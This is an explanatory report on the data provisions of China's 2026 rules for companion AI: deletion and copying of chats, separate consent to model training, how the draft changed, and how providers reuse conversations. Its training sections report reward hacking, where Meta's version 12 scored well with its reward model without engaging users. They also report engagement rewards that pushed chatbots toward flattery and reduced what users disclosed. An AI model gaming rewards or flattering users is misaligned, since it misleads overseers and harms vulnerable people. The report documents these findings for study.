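# User data in China's companion AI rules: intimate conversations, chat-history deletion and consent to model training

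## The rules and where they stand

The Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services (the Measures) are China's national rules for companion AI, meaning services that imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. They apply to providers, the organisations and individuals that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Five government agencies issued the Measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had published a draft for comment in December 2025, which never had legal force.

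On user data, the draft and the Measures differ mainly in their rules for training AI models. The draft would have required a user's separate consent before a provider trained a model on any of their conversations. The Measures require this consent only for conversations that count as sensitive personal information, such as details of the user's health. Accounts of the rules written in early 2026 therefore describe a stricter training clause than the one now in force. Both texts let users delete their chat history, and the Measures add a right to copy it.

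### Companion services and their market

The user of a companion service talks to a character. The provider can give that character a name, a temperament, a way of speaking and even a life story, the legal commentator Ma Yufei writes in *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), published in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报). Long-term memory keeps the character consistent between conversations. The rules define the service as one that simulates a person's personality traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or study tools unless these involve such interaction.

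Chinese companion apps include Xingye, Zhumengdao and ByteDance's Maoxiang. Until the summer of 2026, many people also kept companions in general-purpose assistants that let users build their own characters. Tencent's Yuanbao withdrew that feature on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen did so around 15 July, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Some of the lost characters imitated dead relatives or partners. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang. In March 2026 Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million, but these figures count everyone who opened the apps, and nobody has published how many of them had a companion there.

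Just Security quotes Chinese state media as valuing the "intelligent companion market" at 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) in 2025 and forecasting more than 120 billion yuan by 2027, with people aged 18 to 24 making up about 65 percent of users. The label is broad enough to include companion robots as well as chat apps, so the estimate probably overstates what people spend on conversation alone.

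### From draft to law

Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* gives the four dates that matter:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2025 | The CAC publishes the draft and invites comments |
| 25 January 2026 | The comment period closes |
| 10 April 2026 | Five agencies issue the final Measures |
| 15 July 2026 | The Measures take effect |

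The CAC drafted the first text alone and published it under its Chinese name, 国家互联网信息办公室 (2025). Four more agencies signed the final one:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the State Administration for Market Regulation

Under Article 4 of the Measures, the CAC still coordinates supervision across the country, and the other bodies act within their own fields. The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) has translated the Measures in full in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

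The Measures are departmental rules, which rank below laws passed by China's national legislature. Article 1 lists the laws and regulations they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021. The Measures use terms such as "sensitive personal information" and "separate consent" without defining them, so providers have to take their meaning from the PIPL. Latham & Watkins note that a companion provider must also still comply with earlier regulations on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI (2023).

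Chinese regulators often leave the detail of a rule to technical standards, but these offer little detail on companion AI. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reported in February that the standards committee TC260 had asked for submissions towards a companion AI standard while the CAC was revising the draft. On 26 November 2026, Ma still described turning legal wording into testable parameters as a difficulty in practice. The same day, another legal commentator, Cui Jingzi, argued in 法治日报's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026) that more detailed rules are needed to protect users' rights under the Measures. A provider that wants to know what an adequate deletion button looks like has little to go on beyond a sentence of the Measures and the general privacy law.

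### Why the agencies acted

Addiction and self-harm were the main worries. Chinese policy circles often cited a US case in which the mother of a Florida teenager who had killed himself sued Character.ai and Google. She alleged that her son had become deeply attached to an AI character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the parties later settled. Singer and Sheehan found no incident in China with comparable publicity, but they point to the same concern in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, an official document from September 2025 that lists addiction to and dependence on human-like AI products as risks. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, by 贾 and 龙 (2026), two lawyers at the firm Han Kun, also attributes some of the urgency to media reports of extreme incidents, without saying where these happened.

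The Chinese survey evidence covers only young people. When the China Youth and Children Research Center questioned over 8,500 under-18s in 2025, more than a fifth said that they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The result looks less stark in a Zhejiang Daily commentary, *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (董, 2026), according to which the children were answering about moments when something troubled them. The same commentary cites a hospital team in Wenzhou that surveyed more than 40,000 pupils and found that overuse of AI disrupted normal life for about 13 percent. Both surveys, as reported, concern AI in general, so they support a worry about children and chatbots but don't measure the effects of companion apps.

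Privacy was a lesser theme, but Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists information security alongside emotional dependence among the growing risks of these services. Long-term memory connects the two risks. Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University, interviewed by the Science and Technology Daily for 崔 (2026), *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, linked the withdrawal of custom characters from Doubao and Qwen to their long-term memory and role settings, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person. Ma describes memory as an accumulation of the user's preferences, private matters and emotional weak points. It improves the service, but it also gives the provider a way to manipulate the user that a later review of single messages would hardly detect.

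The Measures' safety duties, however, require a provider to notice when a user is in extreme distress or shows signs of dependence, which it can hardly do without analysing the conversations. Providers should protect privacy while they do this, but the Measures do not specify how. A companion provider will therefore always process intimate conversations to some extent, and the data clauses limit what else it may do with them.

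### Terms from the privacy law

Under the PIPL, personal information is any recorded information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A chat log tied to an account or a phone number qualifies even if the user never typed a name. Replacing the account number with a code only de-identifies the log. The law still applies because someone who holds the key can link the log back to the user. The PIPL does not cover anonymised data, which nobody can link to a person or restore to its earlier form. Long companion chats are hard to anonymise because a user's workplace, illness and family quarrels may identify them without a name.

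Sensitive personal information is the narrower class on which the training clause now turns. It covers information whose leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The PIPL gives examples:

- biometric data
- religious belief
- specific identities
- medical and health information
- financial accounts
- a person's movements
- any personal information about a child under 14

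The list does not include feelings or relationships. A message about them qualifies only if it meets the general test of likely harm or also reveals something on the list.

Consent under the PIPL must be informed, voluntary and explicit. It is one of several legal grounds for handling personal information; another is that the provider needs the information to perform its contract with the user. Separate consent is stricter: the provider must ask about one specific use on its own. If a companion app mentions model training deep in its terms of service, a user who taps a single "I agree" button under those terms has not given separate consent to training. The provider would come much closer to obtaining it by using a screen to ask only whether it may train its model on the user's health conversations, and leaving the user free to refuse.

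Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, argued in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) that companion robot companies should ask for consent to model training prominently and separately. This goes further than the Measures, which require separate consent for training only when the conversation is sensitive. Zhang also argued that buying or activating a device does not grant a permanent, irrevocable licence to the user's data.

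A provider gets much less data if it has to ask first. Under opt-out, it can use the data unless the user objects, and most people never open the settings page. Under opt-in, which includes separate consent, it can't use the data until the user agrees. Chinese standards before the draft allowed collection by default if users could opt out. Singer and Sheehan expected a general switch to opt-in to be "a major blow to companies", almost all of which train on user conversations, and thought the draft's consent clause was especially likely to be softened or removed. The final text softened it roughly as they predicted. The agencies have not given their reasons, and lobbying by companies is only one possible explanation.

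### Training and memory

A companion can use an old conversation in two quite different ways, and the rules bear on them differently.

Training changes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces. Software feeds the model a passage, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning is the same kind of process on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as conversations that users rated highly. Afterwards, the influence of any one conversation is spread across the weights and mixed with that of everything else. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, a help page from the US developer of the Claude models, models pick up general patterns from text rather than storing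 it as a database does. This is roughly true, although language models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word.

The app's memory feature does not change the model's weights. It stores notes, summaries or excerpts of past chats outside the model, usually in a database under the user's account. When the user writes again, the app searches this store and sends the model whatever seems relevant along with the new message. The model can then use that information in its reply.

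A user might tell her companion in March that she has stopped taking her antidepressants. If the app has a memory feature, it might save a one-line note, retrieve it in June when she mentions that she is sleeping badly, and have the companion ask about the medication. If she deletes the note and her account holds no other copy of the information, later replies can't use it. If the provider trains a model on her message, it becomes one example among millions. It may affect how the model talks to other people about medication, and there is no single entry in the model that the provider could erase.

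The training clause in the Measures covers only the use of conversations to train models. A provider that never trains on conversations can still hold years of them in memory, where the rules on security, sharing, copying and deletion apply. A provider may also delete a chat from a user's account after training a model on it.

### "Interaction data" in the two texts

Both the draft and the Measures refer to users' "interaction data" (用户交互数据 in the draft). Neither uses the phrase "emotional interaction data", though commentators sometimes do. A service is covered because it offers emotional interaction, and whatever passes between it and the user is then interaction data, whether or not the exchange is emotional. Neither text defines the term further, and chat records are the only example either gives. This leaves some doubt about whether the term covers things the provider derives from a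 chat, such as a memory note or a score for the user's emotional state.

A recipe that a user requests from a virtual girlfriend and a confession the user makes to her are both interaction data, which the user may delete or copy. The Measures treat them differently for training only if the confession contains sensitive personal information. A sentence about a blood test result would more surely qualify than a long, emotional account of a failed friendship. If the user makes the same confession to a work assistant that falls outside the Measures, these data clauses do not apply, and the confession is protected instead by the PIPL and other general rules, including the 2023 regulation on generative AI.

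## What the draft said about user data and what became law

The draft covered user data in Articles 14 and 15. The Measures cover it in Articles 16 and 17, which keep much of the draft's wording. The table compares the CAC's Chinese text of the draft with City-Yuwa's translation of the Measures. "Minor mode" is a restricted version of the service that providers must offer for users under 18.

| Subject | Draft, Articles 14 and 15 | Measures, Articles 16 and 17 |
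|---|---|---|
| Security | Encryption, security audits, access control and similar measures | Encryption, access control and similar measures; providers must also implement "data property rights" and similar systems |
| Sharing with third parties | Only with the rights holder's explicit consent, unless a law provides otherwise | Same |
| Sharing minors' data | Guardian's separate consent as well, for data from minor mode | No special rule |
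| User's options | Delete chat records and other past interaction data | Copy or delete them |
| Guardian's options | Ask the provider to delete a minor's past interaction data | No express rule |
| Model training | Separate consent for interaction data and for sensitive personal information, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise | Same condition, but only for interaction data that is sensitive personal information |
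| Handling under-14s' personal information | No general rule | Consent of a parent or other guardian |
| Compliance audit on minors' data | Every year | As national rules require, with no interval given |

### The training clause

The draft barred training on "users' interaction data, users' sensitive personal information" without separate consent. The Chinese text puts a list comma between the two terms, so the ban covered data of either kind. Article 16 of the Measures narrows the ban to interaction data that is also the user's sensitive personal information.

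Suppose a user complains to her companion about a colleague and then mentions that she has bipolar disorder. Under the draft, the provider would have needed separate consent before training on either remark. The Measures require this consent for the diagnosis, but for the complaint only if the complaint meets the PIPL's general test of likely harm. Most of what people tell a companion is probably more like the complaint.

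The clause also no longer covers sensitive information outside conversations, such as a user's payment details. This matters less, because the PIPL protects such information anyway. For children under 14, the clause still covers conversations as broadly as the draft did. The PIPL treats all their personal information as sensitive, so the clause applies to every conversation that a provider can tie to a child of that age, including one about homework.

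In a smaller change, Article 11 of the Measures drops the requirement in Article 10 of the draft that training data come from traceable sources, though the sources must still be lawful. A provider that keeps no record of where its training data came from can't easily show whether a particular user's conversations are in it.

The agencies tightened the rules in one respect. The draft prohibited services from inducing users to reveal, or extracting from them, "classified or sensitive information". Article 8 of the Measures prohibits generating content that induces users to reveal, or extracts from them, private matters, personal information, or state, work or trade secrets. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026), by Economic Information Daily, gives the Chinese wording. A companion that keeps steering the conversation towards a user's sex life could break this rule even if the provider never trains a model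 on the answers. But a companion has to ask personal questions to be useful, and the Measures don't explain when a question becomes extraction.

### Copying, deletion and children's data

The right to copy is only partly new, because the PIPL already lets people consult and copy their personal information. The PIPL also requires deletion in certain situations, such as when a user withdraws consent. The Measures turn these general rights into options that the provider must offer to every user. The wording ("copying, deletion and so on") is open-ended, so it may cover other options, but the text doesn't indicate which.

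The draft would have let guardians request the deletion of a minor's conversations and required their separate consent before a provider shared data from minor mode. The final Measures dropped both provisions. Guardians can still request deletion under national regulations on protecting minors online, in force since 2024. Article 17 of the Measures, like the PIPL, requires a guardian's consent for handling the personal information of children under 14, so their data keeps most of its protection. The main difference is for users aged 14 to 17, whose data a provider may share without a guardian's separate consent if it meets the ordinary conditions.

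The Measures are stricter than the draft about which companions minors may have. The draft would have let minors use emotional companionship services with a guardian's explicit consent. Article 14 of the Measures forbids virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18. If providers comply, they should collect fewer intimate conversations from minors.

### Audits and "data property rights"

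The draft listed security audits alongside encryption and access control, but the Measures leave them out. In Chinese computing rules, a security audit usually means recording and reviewing who did what on a system. For a companion app, such records would show which employees had opened users' chats. The list in the Measures still ends with "and other measures", so a regulator could expect audits anyway, but the duty is no longer explicit.

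The agencies removed audits elsewhere too. Under the draft, provincial regulators would have reviewed audit results every year and could have audited providers on site. The Measures mention only reviews of assessment reports and on-site inspections.

Providers probably still have to audit their handling of minors' data every year. Article 17 requires them to audit "in accordance with relevant national rules", and the regulations on protecting minors online already require a yearly audit.

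Article 16 opens with a duty to implement "data property rights" (数据产权) and similar systems as the law provides. The draft had no equivalent. China's central leadership introduced data property rights in a December 2022 policy document, which separates the right to hold data from the right to process it and the right to sell products made from it. A national service for registering such rights had only just begun trial operation in September 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *数据也可申请全国通用“身份证”了* (2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration opened a consultation on applying the system to AI companies' use of data, as Jiemian News reported in *国家数据局：推动数据产权制度在人工智能用数领域运用* (2026).

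The phrase may not help users. In the 法治日报 interview on companion robots, Zhang Li called "the data belongs to the user" a statement of values, not a rigorous legal judgement. Zhang argued that users have legal control over their personal information, but that the data products, model parameters and properly anonymised results a company has lawfully produced cannot simply be assigned to a single user. On this view, a user who wants the influence of her data removed from a trained model may face the provider's own claim to the parameters. Wang Fei, a lawyer in the same interview, favoured a separate licence for each way of using the data. Article 16 mentions property rights in a sentence about security without explaining the connection, and it does not establish a provider's claim to the parameters.

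### What the training clause adds to the PIPL

China has no dedicated AI statute, so regulators had to base these rules on more general laws, as 贾 and 龙 noted when the draft came out. The relevant law for model training is the PIPL, which already covers most of what Article 16 requires.

PIPL Article 29 requires separate consent for handling sensitive personal information, and training a model on that information counts as handling it. PIPL Article 28 also requires a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict protection, even if the user has consented. PIPL Article 14 requires new consent when the purpose changes. If a user agrees to let an app process her health conversations so that the companion can answer her, that consent does not cover training. Even without Article 16 of the Measures, the provider would need her separate consent for training in nearly all cases.

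The draft would have added much more to existing law. The PIPL requires separate consent only in particular situations, which do not include training on ordinary conversations. For that training, the 2023 regulation on generative AI requires the user's consent or another legal ground, and providers have relied on letting users opt out. The agencies kept only the part of the draft's clause that overlapped with the PIPL.

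What remains could matter in a dispute over the legal ground for using data. On a common reading, PIPL Article 29 requires separate consent only when the provider relies on consent rather than another ground in Article 13, such as its contract with the user. A provider might then argue that training on users' health conversations is part of the contract, because its companion has to learn from users to deliver the service they signed up for. This argument is weak because an app can answer users without training a model on their messages.

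Article 16 of the Measures weakens that argument. It prohibits training on sensitive conversations unless the user gives separate consent or a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The provider could still reply that the PIPL is a law and that its Article 13 provides otherwise, which would leave sensitive conversations with the same protection as before. The second exception is probably better read as requiring a rule that specifically permits training on these conversations, since otherwise the prohibition would do almost nothing, but the Measures don't settle the point.

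Article 16 also has some practical value because it explicitly mentions model training, which the PIPL does not. A provider will find it harder to pass training off as "service improvement", and a user who complains can cite a single sentence. The penalties are no heavier, since under Article 30 of the Measures existing laws apply to violations first. Fines for serious violations of the PIPL can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of annual turnover, while the Measures' own fines, for cases that no other law covers, are capped at 200,000 yuan.

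### The argument over the draft

The CAC asked for comments by email or post and did not promise in its notice to publish them. The public record of the dispute therefore consists of commentary, much of it by people who work in the affected industries.

One of the most detailed objections came from Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large Chinese securities firm who writes about data law on WeChat. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, summarised and translated his article in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*. Chen He accepted that companion AI is a high-risk area but thought the draft's compliance burden was very high, and he expected AI companies to object together. He argued that high-quality training data is already scarce and that user feedback is important for fine-tuning models. The existing standard on generative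 AI lets a company train on conversations by default if the user can reach the off switch within four clicks. To show what separate consent would change, Chen He reproduced Doubao's opt-out screen and asked readers whether they would agree if the same request appeared as soon as they opened the app.

Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* made the same point more bluntly. Its author, whom Ding describes as an analyst at a big Chinese technology company, wrote that under separate consent such data would be "almost impossible to obtain". Neither writer gave figures on how many users would refuse, so the size of the loss is a plausible guess. But if nearly everyone would refuse when asked plainly, that is also a good reason to ask, because companies have been collecting conversations by default from people who would rather not give them.

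Singer and Sheehan, writing from outside the industry, similarly called the training clause the most burdensome of the draft's operations requirements. They were concerned partly because the draft's definition of a companion service could have covered almost any chatbot that responds to feelings. They argued that applying the clause that broadly would have seriously damaged China's competitiveness in AI, and they assumed that CAC officials knew this.

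Geopolitechs also objected to the clauses on minors. If a service collected data from a 16-year-old in minor mode, it might need separate consent from both the teenager and the guardian. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical case of a parent who emails the platform to delete a teenager's years of conversations with a virtual companion, when those conversations may be the teenager's only outlet for stress. The draft gave the provider no way to resolve such a conflict.

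The case for the draft got less detailed treatment. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote an official interpretation that Geopolitechs summarises. He put data privacy first among the risks of companion AI, because these systems handle users' most intimate emotions and thoughts. But he gave the rules' three aims as protecting human dignity, preventing dependence and protecting life, and he didn't single out the training clause. Business Insider's *China is considering a raft of new controls for training AI* (2025) cited analysts who thought the draft fitted Beijing's emphasis on user safety and the collective public interest.

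Academic writing on the rules has focused on other issues. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compared the draft with laws in New York and California. She found that the American laws leave the relationship largely to the user's choice and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the design. The training clause doesn't fit this contrast well, since it leaves the decision to the individual user. After the final text came out, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticised it in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), mainly for imprecise definitions, uncertainty about who is regulated, and a crude way of identifying vulnerable users.

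### Why the text changed

Critics publicly attacked the broad training clause and the agencies then narrowed it, but the reason for the change is not on record. Economic Information Daily's report on the day the Measures took effect lists official aims such as healthy development of the industry, national security and the protection of lawful rights. These are nearly word for word the aims in Article 1 of the draft, so they can't explain why the final text differs.

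Industry pressure may explain the changes, and some evidence fits that explanation. Geopolitechs criticised three data provisions, on training consent, double consent for minors' data and deletion by guardians, and all three were narrower or gone by April. Chen He expected significant changes because the 2023 regulation on generative AI had changed a lot between draft and final text. Ding gives the example that the draft of that regulation required developers to ensure that training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, while the final version only required effective measures to improve it in these respects.

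Other edits suggest that economic policy mattered more in the final text than in the draft. The draft's chapter on "service rules" became a chapter on promoting and regulating services, with a new article supporting domestic algorithms and chips. The state planning commission and the industry ministry joined as issuing agencies. The final text also dropped the draft's burdensome requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide.

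But companies did not get everything they might have wanted. The ban on virtual partners for minors closes off part of the market, and the draft had contained no fines of its own. The agencies also limited the Measures to services with continuous emotional interaction, which largely addressed Singer and Sheehan's worry about chatbots in general. The agencies still narrowed the training clause, even though a wide clause would have harmed the AI industry much less than Singer and Sheehan had feared once that limit was in place.

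The edit may also have a legal explanation. China's Legislation Law does not allow departmental rules to add to people's or companies' duties without a basis in a law or a State Council instrument. Requiring separate consent before training on ordinary conversations went beyond the PIPL, and lawyers at the added agencies may have doubted that the CAC could impose this requirement. But the Measures contain other duties that are hard to trace to a statute, so legal caution can't fully explain the edit. Commercial pressure, industrial policy and legal caution are all consistent with it, and the published record doesn't show how much each contributed.

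### Summaries that describe the wrong text

Much of the English-language coverage dates from the consultation and is still easy to find. CADE's *China moves to tighten rules on using chat logs to train AI systems*, for example, describes a requirement that platforms get explicit consent before using conversations to improve their models. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) came out on 1 April, nine days before the final text. Both present the rules as a draft, but a reader or a later article can mistake the proposal for the law.

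Even specialists have stated the final rule too broadly. Duan Zhichao and three colleagues at Han Kun reviewed the Measures on 20 April in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026). They wrote that using data to train companion models requires separate consent, though Article 16 requires it only for sensitive personal information. They also warned that the industry's opt-out systems might need to change. Their reading is defensible as cautious advice, since a provider that can't reliably identify sensitive conversations may have to ask for consent to use all of them.

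If a summary places the training rule in Article 15, or lists separate consent as a requirement for training on any conversation, it describes the draft. A developer who relies on such a summary will ask for more consent than the Measures require. The mistake is worse for users, who may wrongly believe that a provider needs their permission to train on anything they tell a companion.

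## How companion apps collect and reuse conversations

A user of a companion app sees one chat thread, but the provider may copy her messages into several other places. Suppose she writes that her father's scan was bad and that she hasn't told her husband. Companies rarely publish their storage designs. Few apps will have every store in this table, but a large service plausibly could.

| Store | What it holds after her message | Main use |
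|---|---|---|
| Chat log | The message and the reply, with times and her account number | Displaying the thread |
| Prompt log | The full text that the app sent to the model | Finding faults |
| Memory | A note that her father is ill and her husband doesn't know | Later replies |
| Search index | Numbers that represent the meaning of the note or message | Finding relevant memories |
| Emotion and risk labels | A distress score, a self-harm flag | Safety responses, product analysis |
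| Engagement records | Reply times, requests for a new answer, session length, payments | Comparing and training models |
| Annotation files | An excerpt with a worker's ranking or rewritten reply | Training and testing |
| Training sets | Selected excerpts, usually without her account number | Changing a model's weights |
| Identity records | Her age and an emergency contact | Duties under the Measures |

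Backups may hold further copies of any of these.

### From the message to the reply

For each reply, the app builds a prompt from the character's description, the recent conversation, any relevant memory notes and the new message. A prompt can therefore repeat something the user confided weeks ago. If the app logs its prompts, it may save another copy of that information each time the user sends a message.

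To find the relevant notes, many apps convert each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The app converts the new message in the same way and retrieves the notes with the closest numbers. A companion can therefore connect "I hate hospitals" with a note about a scan, even though the two share no words.

Memory may also contain things the user never said. TMTPost's *AI越懂你，风险越大* (2026), an article that ends by promoting one company's memory product, gives the example of a user who writes less than usual. An app could record that she wrote little, which is an observation, or that she is tired, which is a guess. Recording that she is a withdrawn person is risky because that conclusion could affect every later conversation. The article also cites STALE, a test of whether models can detect that a memory is out of date. The best model got 55.2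 percent right.

Other software may classify the user's state of mind. Slingshot AI, which develops a mental-health chatbot called Ash, described its labels in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026). It used language models to check users' messages for 22 behaviours, including vague distress, named emotions such as shame or grief, all-or-nothing thinking, and affection for the chatbot. The labels are noisy. The share of exchanges in which users were labelled as agreeing with the chatbot ranged from 8.5 to 22.2 percent across four models, even though agreement was one of the easier behaviours to recognise.

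Engagement records can point to the most intimate parts of a chat, though they look less personal. In *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her*, MiniMax describes three years of work on Xingye and its overseas version, Talkie. The company found that users press the "regenerate" button, which requests a different reply, mostly at turning points in the story, such as a confession of love. A record of those clicks therefore shows which moments users cared about most.

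### From conversations to a better model

Chai Research, a US companion app developer, published an early version of the method. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained it on labels that software derived from users' behaviour. The app generated several replies to each message and discarded those with low scores. In tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70 percent longer and retention, the share of users who came back, rose by more than 30 percent. The researchers did not change the chat model, but they planned to fine-tune it on users' latest conversations. Chai Research's *Applied Research* page now lists fine-tuning and preference training among the company's methods, and says that only better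 AI raises "monetization and engagement".

The most detailed account of what followed comes from Meta, which runs user-made AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the underlying model, built between January 2024 and April 2025. Each cycle ran roughly as follows:

1. Meta logged users' conversations, filtered them for safety and for identifying details, and drew a varied sample. No single character could supply more than 3 percent of it.
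2. Annotators read the character's description, the conversation so far and the possible next replies. They picked the more engaging reply or rewrote a poor one.
3. Engineers trained a reward model to predict the annotators' choices.
4. Models wrote several replies to real conversations. The reward model scored them, and the best reply went into the training set if its score was high enough.
5. Engineers fine-tuned the chat model on the selected replies, then trained it further with the reward model's scores.
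6. Meta compared the new version with the old one on live users for seven days.

In step 4, the company chooses examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to produce the selected reply when given the conversation. The model usually learns to respond to the user's confession, not to write it, but the confession still affects how the weights change.

In preference training, the chat model writes several replies to the same conversation, and the reward model scores them. The software then adjusts the chat model's weights to make the higher-scoring replies more likely, without needing an example answer to copy. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 percent. Engineers train the reward model by adjusting it until these predictions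 fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

Meta also trained models to predict users' behavior, such as whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up or a heart. It used the continuation and thumbs-up predictions to help select fine-tuning examples, but decided against training directly on them. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained on that signal could learn to flatter.

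Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in breadth (which reflects how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (which reflects how much they used them when they did). The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, yet depth was 2.9 percent lower in the live test. The model had learned to write replies that scored well without engaging people more. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

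MiniMax trains the model behind Xingye in a similar loop. It collects signals such as regenerated replies and session length, filters out misleading ones, trains the model on the preferences it infers, releases the new version and starts again. It treats session length as a good predictor of satisfaction and the number of messages as a weaker one. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on the company's main models, also describes role-play training on feedback from real product use. MiniMax gives no engagement figures for this training, so Meta's results are only a rough guide to what Xingye gains from it.

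These pipelines train several models, including reward models and predictors of user behaviour. Article 16 of the Measures refers to model training without limiting it to the model that writes the replies. A provider would therefore probably need separate consent even if it trained only a reward model on sensitive conversations.

### Why intimate conversations are valuable

Old conversations lose much of their value for training. Meta trained the same model separately on conversations with its latest version and on conversations with earlier ones. The recent data produced 10.6 percent more depth. Reward models also quickly became less accurate. One that Meta trained on data up to September 2024 correctly predicted annotators' choices 72.5 percent of the time for that month's batch but only 55.8 percent for November's, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This gives a company that wants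 to keep improving its companion a reason to keep collecting conversations.

Automatic selection can favour intimate material even if nobody intends it. Meta tried choosing conversations with low average reward scores, on the theory that these were difficult for its model. This over-represented role-play and romantic conversations by a factor of four, because the reward model systematically scored longer conversations lower. Meta then switched to a different measure of difficulty.

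A user's chat history also makes it harder for her to leave. TMTPost argues that a competitor can license the same model and imitate the same character, but can't easily rebuild a user's months or years of history with her companion. MiniMax noticed a related effect when it replaced the model behind existing characters. Even a better model could upset long-term users because the character no longer sounded the same.

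Providers also charge users directly for intimate content. Beijing Daily tested Xingye in July for its article *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). After more than ten exchanges with a new character, the app displayed a notice that a document, possibly about the user, had appeared. Opening it cost the equivalent of 4 yuan, and unlocking the record of a "confession" cost 2 yuan. According to the parent company's listing prospectus, which the newspaper cites, Xingye and Talkie together brought in $18.75 million in the first three quarters of 2025, or 35.1 percent of the company's revenue. About $7.6 million of this came from purchases and subscriptions by 1.39 million paying users, which is less than $6 each over nine months, so a provider needs many users who keep coming back.

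Companies can replace some of this data with synthetic conversations. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes using one commercial model to play the character and a smaller model to play ten styles of user. The KuaiRP model at first did badly once a conversation passed ten turns. MiniMax also generates dialogues in which models play both parts. Article 11 of the Measures allows training on synthetic data if the provider assesses its safety.

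Synthetic dialogue can teach a model to stay in character, but it is less useful for finding out what brings real people back. Slingshot AI trained simulated users to resemble real ones and compared simulated and live results for 43 pairs of chatbot strategies. The same strategy did better in both for 65 percent of the pairs, which was not clearly better than chance. Agreement rose to 86 percent among the 14 pairs with significant differences in both simulated and live results.

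### What engagement training can do to users

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues found that the odds of a user still being active after 14 days rose by 8 percent for every 10-point increase in the share of heart reactions. Meta's researchers chose this signal to train a reward model. Users tended to give hearts to encouraging, positive replies, so a model trained this way can learn to be warm whether or not that helps the user.

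In the simulated Ash experiments, Zhu and colleagues rewarded a chatbot solely for getting users to agree with it. Predicted retention rose almost as much as under a broader reward that combined 26 signals. Signs of distress fell, but users' messages also became shorter, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. When the researchers rewarded long messages instead, users expressed more distress and dwelt on their problems. A provider that looked only at retention, or only at distress, could have wrongly judged the flattering chatbot a success.

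Their live test had a better outcome. For three weeks, about 6,700 users received a version trained on the broader reward and a similar number received the existing one. The share who returned within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. Users expressed more positive emotion, with no significant change in distress. This suggests that a company can raise retention without obvious short-term harm if it checks for harm first. But the developer ran the test on its own product, and three weeks is too short to show whether users slowly withdraw from other people.

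Evidence on longer use is mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Heavier users at the first survey reported more companionship use and self-disclosure at the second, which 439 people completed. The surveys can't rule out that people whose social lives were already shrinking turned to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a romantic message from either side, conversations went on for more than twice as long on average. Its users were an unusual group, and romance may be common in conversations that would have been long anyway. But even if romance doesn't lengthen conversations, training that rewards long ones could push a model towards romance because the two are correlated.

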